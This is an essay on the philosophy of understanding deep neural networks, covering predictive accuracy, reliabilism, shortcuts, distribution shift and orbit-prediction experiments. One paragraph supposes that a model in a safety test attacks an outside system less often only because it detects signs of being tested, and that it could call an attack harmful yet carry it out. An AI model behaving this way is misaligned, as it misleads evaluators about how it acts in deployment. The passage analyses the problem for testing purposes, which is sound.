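# What scientific understanding of deep neural networks requires beyond predictive accuracy

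## What is left to understand when every weight is known?

A deep neural network is a mathematical function built from many layers of simple operations. Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a body of data. Such networks recognise objects in images, translate, write text and software, and predict the shapes of proteins, often very accurately. Yet in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a survey of philosophical work on machine learning, Beisbart and Räz (2022) report that even computer scientists often do not understand why the networks succeed or what exactly they have learned. This ignorance is odd because anyone with a copy of a network can read every weight in it.

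### How a network computes and how people train it

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative sums with zero. The first layer receives the input (the brightness of each pixel in an image, say), each later layer works on the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer. The layers in between are called hidden layers, and a network with many of them is called deep.

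Here is a network too small to count as deep. It has two inputs, *x* and *y*, one hidden layer with two units, A and B, and one output. Unit A gives *x* the weight 1 and *y* the weight −1. Unit B gives *x* the weight −1 and *y* the weight 1. Both pass on only positive values. The output gives A and B a weight of 1 each and adds them. That makes six weights, and the whole network fits on one line:

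A = max(0, *x* − *y*),  B = max(0, −*x* + *y*),  output = A + B

For the inputs 5 and 2, unit A computes 5 − 2 = 3 and passes on 3. Unit B computes −5 + 2 = −3 and passes on 0. The output is 3.

Nobody needs to know such weights in advance. In supervised learning, the form of training that Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, takes as his main case, people first collect inputs paired with correct outputs. A loss function turns the gap between the network's outputs and the correct ones into a single number. Gradient descent then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small way in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for all the weights together, L for the loss and *t* for the step, the rule is

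θ(*t*+1) = θ(*t*) − η ∇L(θ(*t*))

where ∇L, the gradient, collects the slopes of the loss for each weight, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Suppose the weight between unit A and the output in the small network starts at 0.5 instead of the correct 1, and a training example pairs the inputs 5 and 2 with the answer 3. The network outputs 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The squared-error loss is (1.5 − 3)² = 2.25, and its slope for this weight is 2 × (1.5 − 3) × 3 = −9. The slope is negative, so increasing the weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.45 to 0.95, the output becomes 2.85, and the loss falls to 0.0225. Real training adjusts every weight at once over many steps, usually with a small random batch of examples at each step.

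A network could achieve a low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so researchers usually split their data into a training set, which they use to train the network, and a test set, which they keep for checking it. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The share of test images that a network classifies correctly is its predictive accuracy, and a network generalises if it does well on data it was not trained on. Training a large language model is slightly different because the text itself supplies the correct answer (the next word), but it still involves repeatedly computing the loss and its gradient, then adjusting the weights.

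### What the full calculation leaves out

Neural networks are easier to observe than most objects of science. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that experimenters can record every weight, every gradient and the output of every unit, and that they know the equation that determines how the weights change because they wrote it. They argue that the obstacle is complexity, since the many weights interact nonlinearly and nobody has found a simple description of the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the researcher to a physicist who knows all the particles and forces and can measure and move each atom at will; such a physicist might still not know why it rains.

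*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) considers an explanation that is available for any behaviour of any network. Given the weights and an input, one can calculate the value of each unit in turn and arrive at the exact output. Given the correct answer as well, one can calculate the loss, the gradient and the next value of every weight. In a sense this explanation is perfect, because it predicts everything the network will do, in training and afterwards. But Jeffares and van der Schaar find it a poor one because, for many open problems, it teaches no general principle that would help anyone make practical progress. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the record of such a calculation for one input the "straightforward explanation". It amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but they find it neither concise nor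 illuminating.

Understanding a network can take more than knowing its weights and following its calculation. The six-weight network's calculation is short enough to do in one's head, yet a person can follow every step of it for the inputs 5 and 2 without noticing what the network does. Size is a further obstacle. Räz considers the entire history behind a single output, including the model, the training process and all the training data, and denies that it is an explanation at all because no human mind could take it in. For large networks, he is surely right that nobody could grasp it.

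We can see what the network computes by considering all possible inputs. If *x* is larger than *y*, unit A passes on *x* − *y* and unit B passes on 0. If *y* is larger, A passes on 0 and B passes on *y* − *x*. If they are equal, both pass on 0. In every case, the network outputs the absolute difference between the inputs, |*x* − *y*|.

That description is short and covers every input, whereas the worked calculation covered only one. It also lets a reader see without calculating that the output stays the same if the inputs are swapped or ten is added to both, and that the output is never negative. These facts follow from the six weights too, but a reader has to derive them. The description can remain true even when the weights change. Doubling the weights going into unit A, to 2 and −2, and halving the weight coming out of it leaves every output the same. Räz therefore distinguishes the function,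 meaning the pairing of inputs with outputs, from the model that computes it.

A short description is not enough for understanding, though. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanations as compressions of what people observe, but add that a compressed computer file is shorter than the original without giving anyone a better understanding of it. A network with billions of weights also may not have a description as neat as "absolute difference". Some researchers expect to find short descriptions of at least parts of such networks, while others think the search is hopeless.

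### Two things called prediction

The word "prediction" has two uses, and arguments about whether prediction is enough often switch between them. Machine-learning researchers call a network's outputs its predictions, so a network that receives a photograph and returns "cat" has predicted a label. A theory can also make predictions about a network, for example that it will reach a certain loss after a certain amount of training, or that it will fail on photographs taken at night.

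A network's predictive accuracy, however high, does not by itself show how well anyone can forecast the network's behaviour. Suppose someone had wanted the small network to compute *x* − *y*, which is negative whenever *y* is larger. The network's outputs would then be wrong for every pair in which *y* exceeds *x*, but the theory that it computes the absolute difference would still be right about all of its outputs, including the wrong ones.

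Calculating a network's behavior in full from its weights is a limiting case of prediction. The calculation is always correct, but doing it means running the network, so it can't be used to forecast what the network will do. Simon and colleagues want a theory that forecasts important facts about training, internal representations and performance, and they accept that it must omit most of the detail. They note that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world and of little use.

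### Explanation and understanding

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what an explanation is without reaching general agreement. This section uses Räz's working definition, that an explanation is an answer to a why-question. For example, "Because a rock hit it" answers "Why did the window shatter?" On this definition, people explain particular facts or regularities, not objects. Thompson makes this point about the brain in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, and it applies equally to networks. A request to "explain this network" has no definite answer until someone specifies which fact about it to explain.

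Understanding, by contrast, is achieved by people, individually or as a scientific community. It differs from the feeling of having understood, which people can have just as easily when they are wrong. Two accounts of understanding are useful for thinking about networks.

Henk de Regt, a philosopher who works from the history of physics, argues that understanding depends on the scientists who use a theory. According to Lawler's *Understanding, explanation, and intelligibility*, a review of de Regt's 2017 book, he holds that scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with observation ("empirical adequacy") and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible when it has qualities that help scientists use it. Which qualities help depends on the scientists, since some need a picture and others a cause or a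 unifying principle. In the quantitative sciences, one sign of intelligibility for de Regt is that scientists can see a theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation.

The full calculation agrees with observation perfectly and contains no contradiction, so if it fails to give understanding, it must lack intelligibility. The description "absolute difference" is intelligible, since anyone can see at once that the order of the inputs will not matter. However, Lawler notes that de Regt presents his sign of intelligibility as sufficient but not necessary, so a theory that lacks it might still be intelligible. Intelligibility also changes with time. Thompson expects deep networks to become more intelligible as researchers develop better tools and concepts, and she warns against too strong a preference for simple theories, because the truth may be complicated.

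Kareem Khalifa ties understanding to knowledge instead. In his model, as described in a *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, understanding comes in degrees. A person understands a fact better the more completely they grasp its "explanatory nexus", meaning all the correct explanations of the fact and the relations between them, and the closer that grasp comes to scientific knowledge. Someone who has followed the calculation for 5 and 2 therefore understands a little about why the output was 3, and would understand more if they also knew the argument by cases.

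In his review of de Regt's *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khalifa objects that a just-so story could apparently meet de Regt's conditions of being intelligible, consistent and in agreement with the observations. Consider the claim that the small network squares the difference between its inputs and then takes the square root. The claim is easy to grasp and always gives the right output, but inspecting units A and B shows that it is false. If the observations include only outputs, the claim seems to meet de Regt's conditions but fails Khalifa's requirement that an explanation be correct. If they also include what happens in the hidden units, it fails de Regt's conditions too.

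Both accounts concern explanatory understanding, which means understanding why something is so. Beisbart and Räz distinguish it from objectual understanding, which means understanding a whole subject and how its parts relate, and which may not require an explanation. A biologist who can classify the beetles of a region has some objectual understanding of them before knowing why any species has its markings. Similarly, an engineer may know which kinds of image a network confuses and which errors tend to occur together without being able to say why any of them occurs. Explanatory and objectual understanding, as discussed here, are both understanding of the network itself. Using a network to understand something else, such as tumours, raises separate problems.

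### Levels of description

The false story about squares and roots gets the function right and the procedure wrong. A distinction from the study of vision helps to keep such errors in view. David Marr proposed in 1982 that anyone who studies an information-processing machine should ask questions at three levels, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply to neural networks. For the small network the answers look like this:

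| Level | Question | Answer for the small network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is the goal of the computation, and why is it appropriate? | To find how far apart two numbers are |
| Algorithmic | Which representations and which steps achieve it? | Subtract each number from the other, replace the negative result with zero, add |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps physically? | Multiplications and additions with six weights, on a computer chip |

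An answer at one level does not settle the others. Squaring and taking the root would serve the same goal by different steps, and a person with a pencil could carry out either procedure. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, researchers know essentially everything there is to know formally about the implementation of neural networks, but lack answers at the algorithmic and computational levels. The relevant level also depends on who is asking. Beisbart and Räz describe a proposal by the philosopher Carlos Zednik that the people who build a network mostly ask how it turns inputs into outputs, which calls for the algorithm and its implementation. A person refused a loan by a network asks why, a question Zednik places at the computational level.

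Marr's questions apply to a machine that already works. They leave out where its weights came from, which is much of what needs explaining in a trained network. If gradient descent had found the six weights from ten examples, the first question would be why the network is also correct on pairs outside those ten, since countless other functions agree with |*x* − *y*| on the ten pairs and differ from it everywhere else. This is the problem of generalisation. A second question is how the weights changed from their random starting values to their final ones, and whether that process follows laws that hold for other networks too. Simon and colleagues hope for a physics of this process. A third question is what the finished network computes and by which steps. They liken this work to biology, and its practitioners call it mechanistic interpretability.

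## Is a good test record enough to rely on a network?

A hospital that uses a network to read scans may not mind that nobody knows how the network does it. The hospital needs correct outputs, and a test set measures how often the network produces them. Several statisticians and philosophers think such evidence can be enough, and their arguments predate deep learning.

### The case for judging by results

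Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, divided statisticians into two cultures. The first assumes that a fairly simple random process produced the data, fits an equation of that form, and draws conclusions from its coefficients. The second treats the process as a black box and looks for any function, such as a neural network, that predicts its outputs from its inputs. Breiman guessed that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture, but he sided with the second.

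Breiman argued that conclusions drawn from a fitted equation are about the equation, and hold for nature only if the equation resembles nature. The usual checks on that resemblance are weak. When he simulated data with seven input variables, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the true relationship was extremely curved. Predictive accuracy is a more direct check because it compares the model's outputs with nature's for the same inputs. In the 1970s Breiman worked on a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which had more chemical samples than its chemists could analyse. He used 25,000 compounds to build a decision tree (a sequence of yes-no questions) that detected chlorine from a compound's mass spectrum, and tested it on another 5,000. The tree was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without.

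Breiman advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why a method works, and he thought accurate models were the better source of information. In one of his examples, 32 of 155 hepatitis patients had died, so guessing that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard method of the first culture, lowered the error only to 17.4%, while a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 12.3%. The forest also identified two closely related variables as important, and either one alone gave an error of 14.3%. A model that barely beats guessing is an unreliable guide to which variables matter. Logistic regression picked two different variables, and using only those raised its error to 22.9%, worse than guessing.

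Medicine offers a precedent for relying on things that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. The philosopher Alex John London emphasised this precedent in a 2019 article, which Ratti and Zuchowski take as their starting point in *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?* London described much of medical knowledge as atheoretical, associationist and opaque, meaning that it rests on observed links between treatments and outcomes, with little theory behind them and no way to trace the steps in between. Randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance, can still show that a drug works.

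Medical theories have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would prevent recurrence, but a series of trials later showed that the theory was false. London therefore opposed any general rule that medical networks must be explainable. If such a rule led a hospital to choose a less accurate system, more diagnoses would be missed. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes this as a consistency argument, which holds that networks should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions and that medicine already tolerates some opacity.

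Researchers have begun to run such trials. Ratti and Zuchowski describe one in which 80,033 women attending breast screening had their scans read either by two people or by one person with an AI system. The two groups had similar rates of cancer detection, and staff had much less work in the AI group. This is better evidence than a score on stored images because it comes from ordinary patients in working clinics.

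Juan Durán and Nico Formanek's *Grounds for trust* (2018) concerns computer simulations, which go through far more steps than any person could check. Durán and Formanek adapted process reliabilism, Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Under their version, computational reliabilism, researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, meaning it yields trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a good espresso from an unreliable machine is just luck, whereas one from a reliable machine makes it more likely that tomorrow's will be good too, even if the drinker doesn't know how the machine works.

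The drinker does need some reason to think the machine reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is meant to solve, and validation, which compares its results with measurements
- robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result
- the record of past successes and failures
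- expert knowledge, which they consider weak evidence on its own

Unlike Goldman, they also require reasons for trusting the checks themselves.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) quotes a 2021 formulation by Durán and Jongsma that applies the same principle to AI systems. The principle fits these systems less closely. A climate simulation starts from equations, so programmers can verify that the code solves them. Nobody has an equation for "this photograph shows a cow", so programmers have to rely much more on validation for a network that classifies photographs.

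### What a test score assumes

Validating a network usually means running it on a test set, and statistics is quite precise about what this can establish. Suppose that the *n* test cases are a random sample from the same source as the future cases, that nobody used them to build or choose the network, and that the network gets a share *a* of them right. Then its accuracy on future cases lies, with roughly 95% confidence, in the range

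*a* ± 1.96 √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*)

For a score of 95%, the margin is about 4.3 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.4 points with 10,000.

The formula does not cover cases from a different source. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, raised this problem in a comment published with Breiman's article. He wrote that a test sample is supposed to represent the future, but it is usually a random sample of the present population, and "things do change". He added that analysts sometimes peek at the test sample while they adjust a model, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

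A network with a good test record can still fail in use. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs, half of cows and half of camels, and 95 of them show a cow on grass or a camel on sand. One network responds only to the background, so it labels those 95 correctly. Another responds only to the animal and makes random mistakes 5% of the time, so it also gets about 95 right. A zoo then uses both networks on photographs in which the background is unrelated to the animal.

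| Photographs | Network that reads the background | Network that reads the animal |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 test photographs | 95 right | about 95 right |
| The 95 with a matching background | 95 right | about 90 right |
| The 5 with a mismatched background | 0 right | about 5 right |
| Zoo photographs, background random | 50% right | 95% right |

The first network's accuracy always equals the share of photographs in which the background matches the animal. When that share drops to a half, the network does no better than chance. A larger test set from the original source would not have revealed this, because testing on 10,000 photographs would only have confirmed more precisely that both networks score 95%.

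A tester can use the five mismatched photographs to tell the networks apart, but only if they think to sort the results by background, which takes some suspicion that the background matters. If the background had matched in all 100 photographs, both networks could have had excellent scores, and no way of sorting the results would have distinguished them.

Researchers call a cue like the background a shortcut. The move from the test photographs to the zoo is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to train and test a network and the data it is later used on. Shortcuts can make a network unreliable after such a shift, and they also make it harder to use the network for scientific explanation. According to Ratti and Zuchowski, people usually discover a shortcut only once the network has started to make mistakes.

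### Equal on the test, different in use

Very different models can have about the same test error. Breiman trained a small neural network 100 times on the same simple data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. He worried that each solution implied a different relationship between the inputs and the output. The solutions may also behave differently on inputs unlike the test data.

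In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained 50 image classifiers with the same design, data and procedure, varying only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, all 50 were right about 76% of the time, with a standard deviation of around 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to around 2.4 points. They found a similar pattern in networks that detect diabetic eye disease, which differed more from one another on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. They call this problem underspecification. The training data and the test score do not determine which of many solutions training will produce, and some of those solutions are worse than others in use.

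The best-known medical case is a 1990s project, described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015), to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. But a set of readable rules learned from the same records included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had saved many of them. Sending such patients home would have taken away the treatment that made them low-risk. The researchers could have corrected for asthma once they knew about it, but they could not look inside the network for other patterns of the same kind, so they decided not to use it on patients.

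A test set from the same hospitals would have missed the problem, because the asthma patients in it had received intensive care too. London, however, argued that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, which was the question the data could answer. The mistake would have been to use it to decide who can safely go without that care. He concluded that developers should work out which decisions a data set can support and test the system on exactly those decisions. This seems right as far as it goes, but the researchers noticed the mismatch because they had a model they could read. Finding it through a trial instead would have meant sending asthma patients home.

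Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models are often impressively accurate under training conditions and then fail in unexpected ways in the real world. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that models able to solve research-level mathematics problems have also asserted that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Success on hard problems is weaker evidence of success on easy ones for these models than for a person, so a tester cannot assume that a model with a high score on difficult questions will get simple ones right.

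A score based on one try per question also doesn't measure how consistent a model is. Suppose a model with a 3% error rate answers five versions of each question. If its errors are independent, it gets all five right for about 86% of questions (0.97⁵), but if it fails every version of the same 3% of questions, it gets all five right for 97%. Someone who relies on a model for the same task every day needs to know which case is closer to the truth.

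In a safety test, a model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. Suppose that testers give two models the chance to attack an outside computer system. The newer model attacks less often, and its outputs more often state that it is in a test. It could be safer everywhere, or only when something suggests a test. In the second case, it would be relying on signs of testing as an image classifier may rely on grass to recognize a cow. The number of attacks in the test would be the same in both cases. Asking the model would not determine which explanation is right, because a model could describe such an attack as harmful and still carry it out.

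### Wider tests and monitoring in use

Reliabilists can answer much of this because they do not equate reliability with a high score. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends computational reliabilism to machine learning and lists three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable. The first is technical performance, which includes accuracy and also how well the system performs under changed conditions. The second is how well the system incorporates established scientific knowledge. The third is scrutiny by others through debate, further experiments and replication.

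Durán applies this to a notorious 2016 network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on some 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure of classification, where 1 is perfect. To rule out memorisation, they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%. Durán still judges the network unreliable because criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and no accepted body of knowledge connects it to the distance between someone's eyes.

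The random-label check shows that the real labels were correlated with something visible in the photographs, but not what that something was. Any difference in how the two sets of photographs were obtained would have produced the same result. Durán rejects the network based on knowledge of the subject, without looking inside it.

The other part of the reliabilist answer is to test in more places and keep testing. Hoadley's company tracked how well its credit-scoring models performed and rebuilt some of its main products every 18 to 24 months. It also limited the influence of any single variable, in case that variable stopped being informative. In one project, Hoadley had the usual test sample and three more taken one, two and three years later, and his preferred model beat a simpler one on all four. Breiman agreed with Hoadley that models must change to stay accurate in new contexts. He thought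 the remedy was to build the model with data from the new context, which may not require a new method. London proposed a similar approach for medicine, in which regulators would approve a system for specified uses, as they approve a drug for specified conditions. Developers would test the system on varied data and in trials before release, then audit it afterwards.

A good test record is enough for many uses. Brad Efron, another commentator on Breiman's article, remarked that the post office is happy with any method that reads handwritten addresses correctly. The zoo could also manage without a theory of its networks. If keepers checked a few dozen photographs in the first week, they would see that one network was guessing and stop using it. Monitoring works well when new cases resemble old ones and mistakes show up quickly and do little harm. Breast screening meets these conditions less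 fully because a missed cancer may take years to appear, so the trial there has to follow the women for longer.

A good test record is a weaker guide to conditions that nobody can sample yet. The statistician D. R. Cox, who disagreed with the main thrust of Breiman's article, accepted that a black box may be best for short-term predictions such as flood forecasts. But he pointed out that people often want predictions for circumstances quite different from those in their data. His examples were the future course of an epidemic and the effect on cancer rates of reducing medical X-rays by 10%. He wrote that such predictions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, and added that when data are scarce and a decision cannot wait, a simple model informed by knowledge of the subject is a reasonable choice.

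Cox was thinking of the process in the world, but sometimes people also need to know about the process in the network. Ratti and Zuchowski borrow an example of a network that has learned to diagnose COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. The virus then mutates, and those symptoms become less typical. Even doctors who know all about the new variant can foresee that the network will fail only if they know it uses those symptoms. Otherwise they have to wait for the errors, which may be acceptable if a laboratory checks each diagnosis within a day, but dangerous if not.

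Rare but grave errors are another weak point. The philosopher Paul Humphreys has argued that a single error can be serious enough to withdraw the label "reliable" from a system, even if it hardly changes the average, as when face recognition picks out an innocent person as a criminal. Tests struggle to rule out such errors. If a system has run *n* times without a serious failure, the highest failure rate *p* that is still plausible (at the 95% level) satisfies

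(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A network that completes a thousand runs without a failure could still fail three times in every thousand. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure, all under the conditions in which the network will be used. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by adding a safeguard, such as a person who reviews each match before the police act. Otherwise, they need evidence of reliability other than the number of successful runs.

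The comparison with drugs also has limits. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that doctors learned from experience that randomised trials work, and could not have inferred it from their ignorance of mechanisms. The similar opacity of networks therefore does not prove that the same trials will suffice for them. In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), a later version of the paper, they treat the comparison as a source of methods to adapt. A pill's composition stays the same after its trial, but developers can update a network, and the earlier evidence is then about the earlier version. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) examines updating in medicine and what a doctor should do when a system disagrees with her. Computational reliabilism suggests deferring to whichever of the two is more reliable, but the article finds that, at present, this does not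 settle the matter. Part of the difficulty is that a system that is better on average may be worse for patients like the one being treated, which would not be visible in an overall score.

Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, raises a more basic objection, that an artefact's reliability depends on its internal features. An espresso machine is reliable because of how its parts work. A reliabilist can accept this and still say that the owner doesn't need to know about the parts. That is a good answer if she only wants coffee tomorrow in the same kitchen, but a weaker one if she wants to know beforehand whether the machine will work at high altitude. To find out, she could try it on a mountain or learn how it heats the water. Such a trial may be impossible for a network whose failure would kill someone, or for one that may behave differently because it is being tested.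 Relying on the network then requires some knowledge of what it computes.

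## Can a network that scientists do not understand explain the world?

Astronomers could predict the positions of the planets long before anyone could explain them. Claudius Ptolemy developed the first successful method in the second century AD, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (2025). He put the Earth at the centre and built the planets' paths from circles. Astronomers of the time knew about ellipses but did not try them because, as *Projection and Invariance in Scientific Explanation* (2026) points out, Aristotelian philosophy required heavenly bodies to move in circles. Johannes Kepler adopted ellipses in the seventeenth century and predicted the planets' positions to within a small fraction of a degree. But *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) notes that he could not say why the planets moved that way. Isaac Newton explained it by showing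 that elliptical orbits follow from a force that weakens with the square of the distance. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) counts this as a deeper understanding of the same motions. The same force also accounts for the motion of falling objects, moons and comets.

A short calculation brings out the difference. Suppose a planet of mass *m* moves in a circle of radius *r* around a star of mass *M*. The star's pull, GM*m*/*r*² (where G is a constant), has to equal *mv*²/*r*, the force that keeps something moving in a circle at speed *v*. The planet covers a distance of 2π*r* in one of its years, *T*, so *v* = 2π*r*/*T*. Putting this into the equation gives

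*T*² = 4π²*r*³/(G*M*)

Kepler had already found that *T*² is proportional to *r*³. In Newton's theory, the relation also depends on the mass of the star. If the Sun were twice as heavy, a planet at the Earth's distance would complete its orbit in about 258 days. Nobody could have worked that out from Kepler's rule alone, because all the planets he studied orbit the same star.

A network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Newton's law, or only a good way of continuing curves.

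### A network trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which. They simulated ten million solar systems, wrote each as a sequence of positions, and trained a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) above 0.9999. Even a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousand times smaller than that of a rule that always guesses the planet's previous position.

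Kepler's ellipses would also have given excellent predictions, so Vafa and colleagues needed a different test. They examined the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some solutions among the many that fit the data. A physicist who knows Newton's law can work out the force all along an orbit after seeing its value at a few points. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the network, meaning they trained it a little further, on the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system, but it predicted the force at the other points poorly.

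They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to its answers. The true law is *F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them correct. Here are two:

*F* ∝ (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂)

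*F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁))

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple method that copies from the most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on its answers recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so a method with the right variables could pass the test. I would not take the odd formulas as five laws stored in the network, though, because a search for a formula will return something even when the numbers follow no simple law.

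The same study suggests how a network can predict well without capturing what produced the data. The researchers also trained networks on move lists from the board game Othello, and the moves these networks ranked highest were legal more than 99% of the time. When they fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, its boards were often wrong but often allowed exactly the same next moves as the true ones. Training had rewarded the network for getting the next move right, and many different boards allow the same next moves.

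Researchers can run this kind of test only on problems whose answers they already know. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa describes such problems as a test bed. If a model does well on them, scientists have more reason to trust it on problems whose answers they don't know.

### Was the law missing, or did the test destroy it?

Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may damage what it is supposed to measure. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the weights. They fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's internal values, to match the force. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. The correlation was 0.45 for a similar weighted sum of the raw positions, so the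 network had done some of the computation needed to find the force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was only 0.05. The researchers found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's encoding of speed and distance, and attributed this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

They also found the opposite error, in which fine-tuning made it appear that a network had learned something it hadn't. None of the networks they trained on a simulated supernova learned to predict it well, and the best correlation between a probe's output and the gas's internal energy was about 0.2. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.71. This is a good reason to distrust fine-tuning as a measure of what a network has learned, since it can err in either direction. The evidence that the orbit network contained Newton's law is weaker. The probe's average error was about 25%, and the formula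 derived from it had a 1/*r*² term plus another term involving distance and the star's mass. As Vafa and colleagues had pointed out, a probe may also detect several quantities inside a network without showing which of them the network uses.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, accepted that the original network had failed and looked for the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated starting values, so the network had to learn from data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. It learned the bins' positions only roughly, and the best linear estimate of a bin's position from its learned values had an R² of 0.86. A network that represents positions imprecisely cannot accurately compute distances or a force that depends on them.

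Liu and colleagues fed exact coordinates to new networks instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. The networks predicted well, but what they encoded depended on how many past positions they received. Newton's mechanics needs only two. For a short time step Δ*t*,

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + acceleration × Δ*t*²

The acceleration is the only unknown on the right, and it comes from the force. A network that receives a hundred positions can do something else, which is to fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Linear probes for both kinds of quantity gave these results:

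| | 2 past positions | 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the shape of the ellipse | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in long forecasts | higher | lower |

The network closer to Kepler made better forecasts, because fitting a curve to many points evens out the noise. Anyone choosing between the two by predictive accuracy would have picked the one that encodes force less precisely. Liu and colleagues speculate that the other network would do better in situations unlike its training data, as Newton's theory does.

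The two goals do not always conflict. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained orbit networks to output a planet's angular momentum as well as its next position, and the forecasts improved even though they did not use the extra output. In a separate experiment with images of a swinging pendulum, they made a network generate its forecasts through learned equations of motion, and the error in the angle over 400 steps fell from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But they warn that extracting a physical quantity more accurately from a network does not necessarily make its long-range forecasts more reliable, since a network can encode the right quantity and make little use of it.

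Nobody has shown that a network trained only to predict orbits learns Newton's law unaided. Liu and colleagues came close by limiting the network to two positions, but they chose two because they knew Newton's mechanics. Given the probe results, the claim that such networks contain only unconnected tricks also looks too strong.

### Sullivan's case for opaque models

Even if a network encodes something like a force, a scientist does not understand gravity just by using the network, any more than someone does by owning an unread copy of Newton's *Principia*. The understanding that matters for science is understanding *with* a network, which means using it to understand something in the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argued that this does not require understanding *of* the network, or at least that scientists already know enough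 about how their networks work.

Sullivan's simplest example is the factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. A computer can find 7! recursively, by treating it as 7 × 6!, then 6! as 6 × 5!, and so on down to 1. Or it can keep a running product and update it at each step. Both methods give 5,040. A climate scientist can use a model that computes factorials to explain a weather pattern without knowing which method the programmer chose. Sullivan calls this an implementation black box and thinks it is harmless as long as the question is about the climate.

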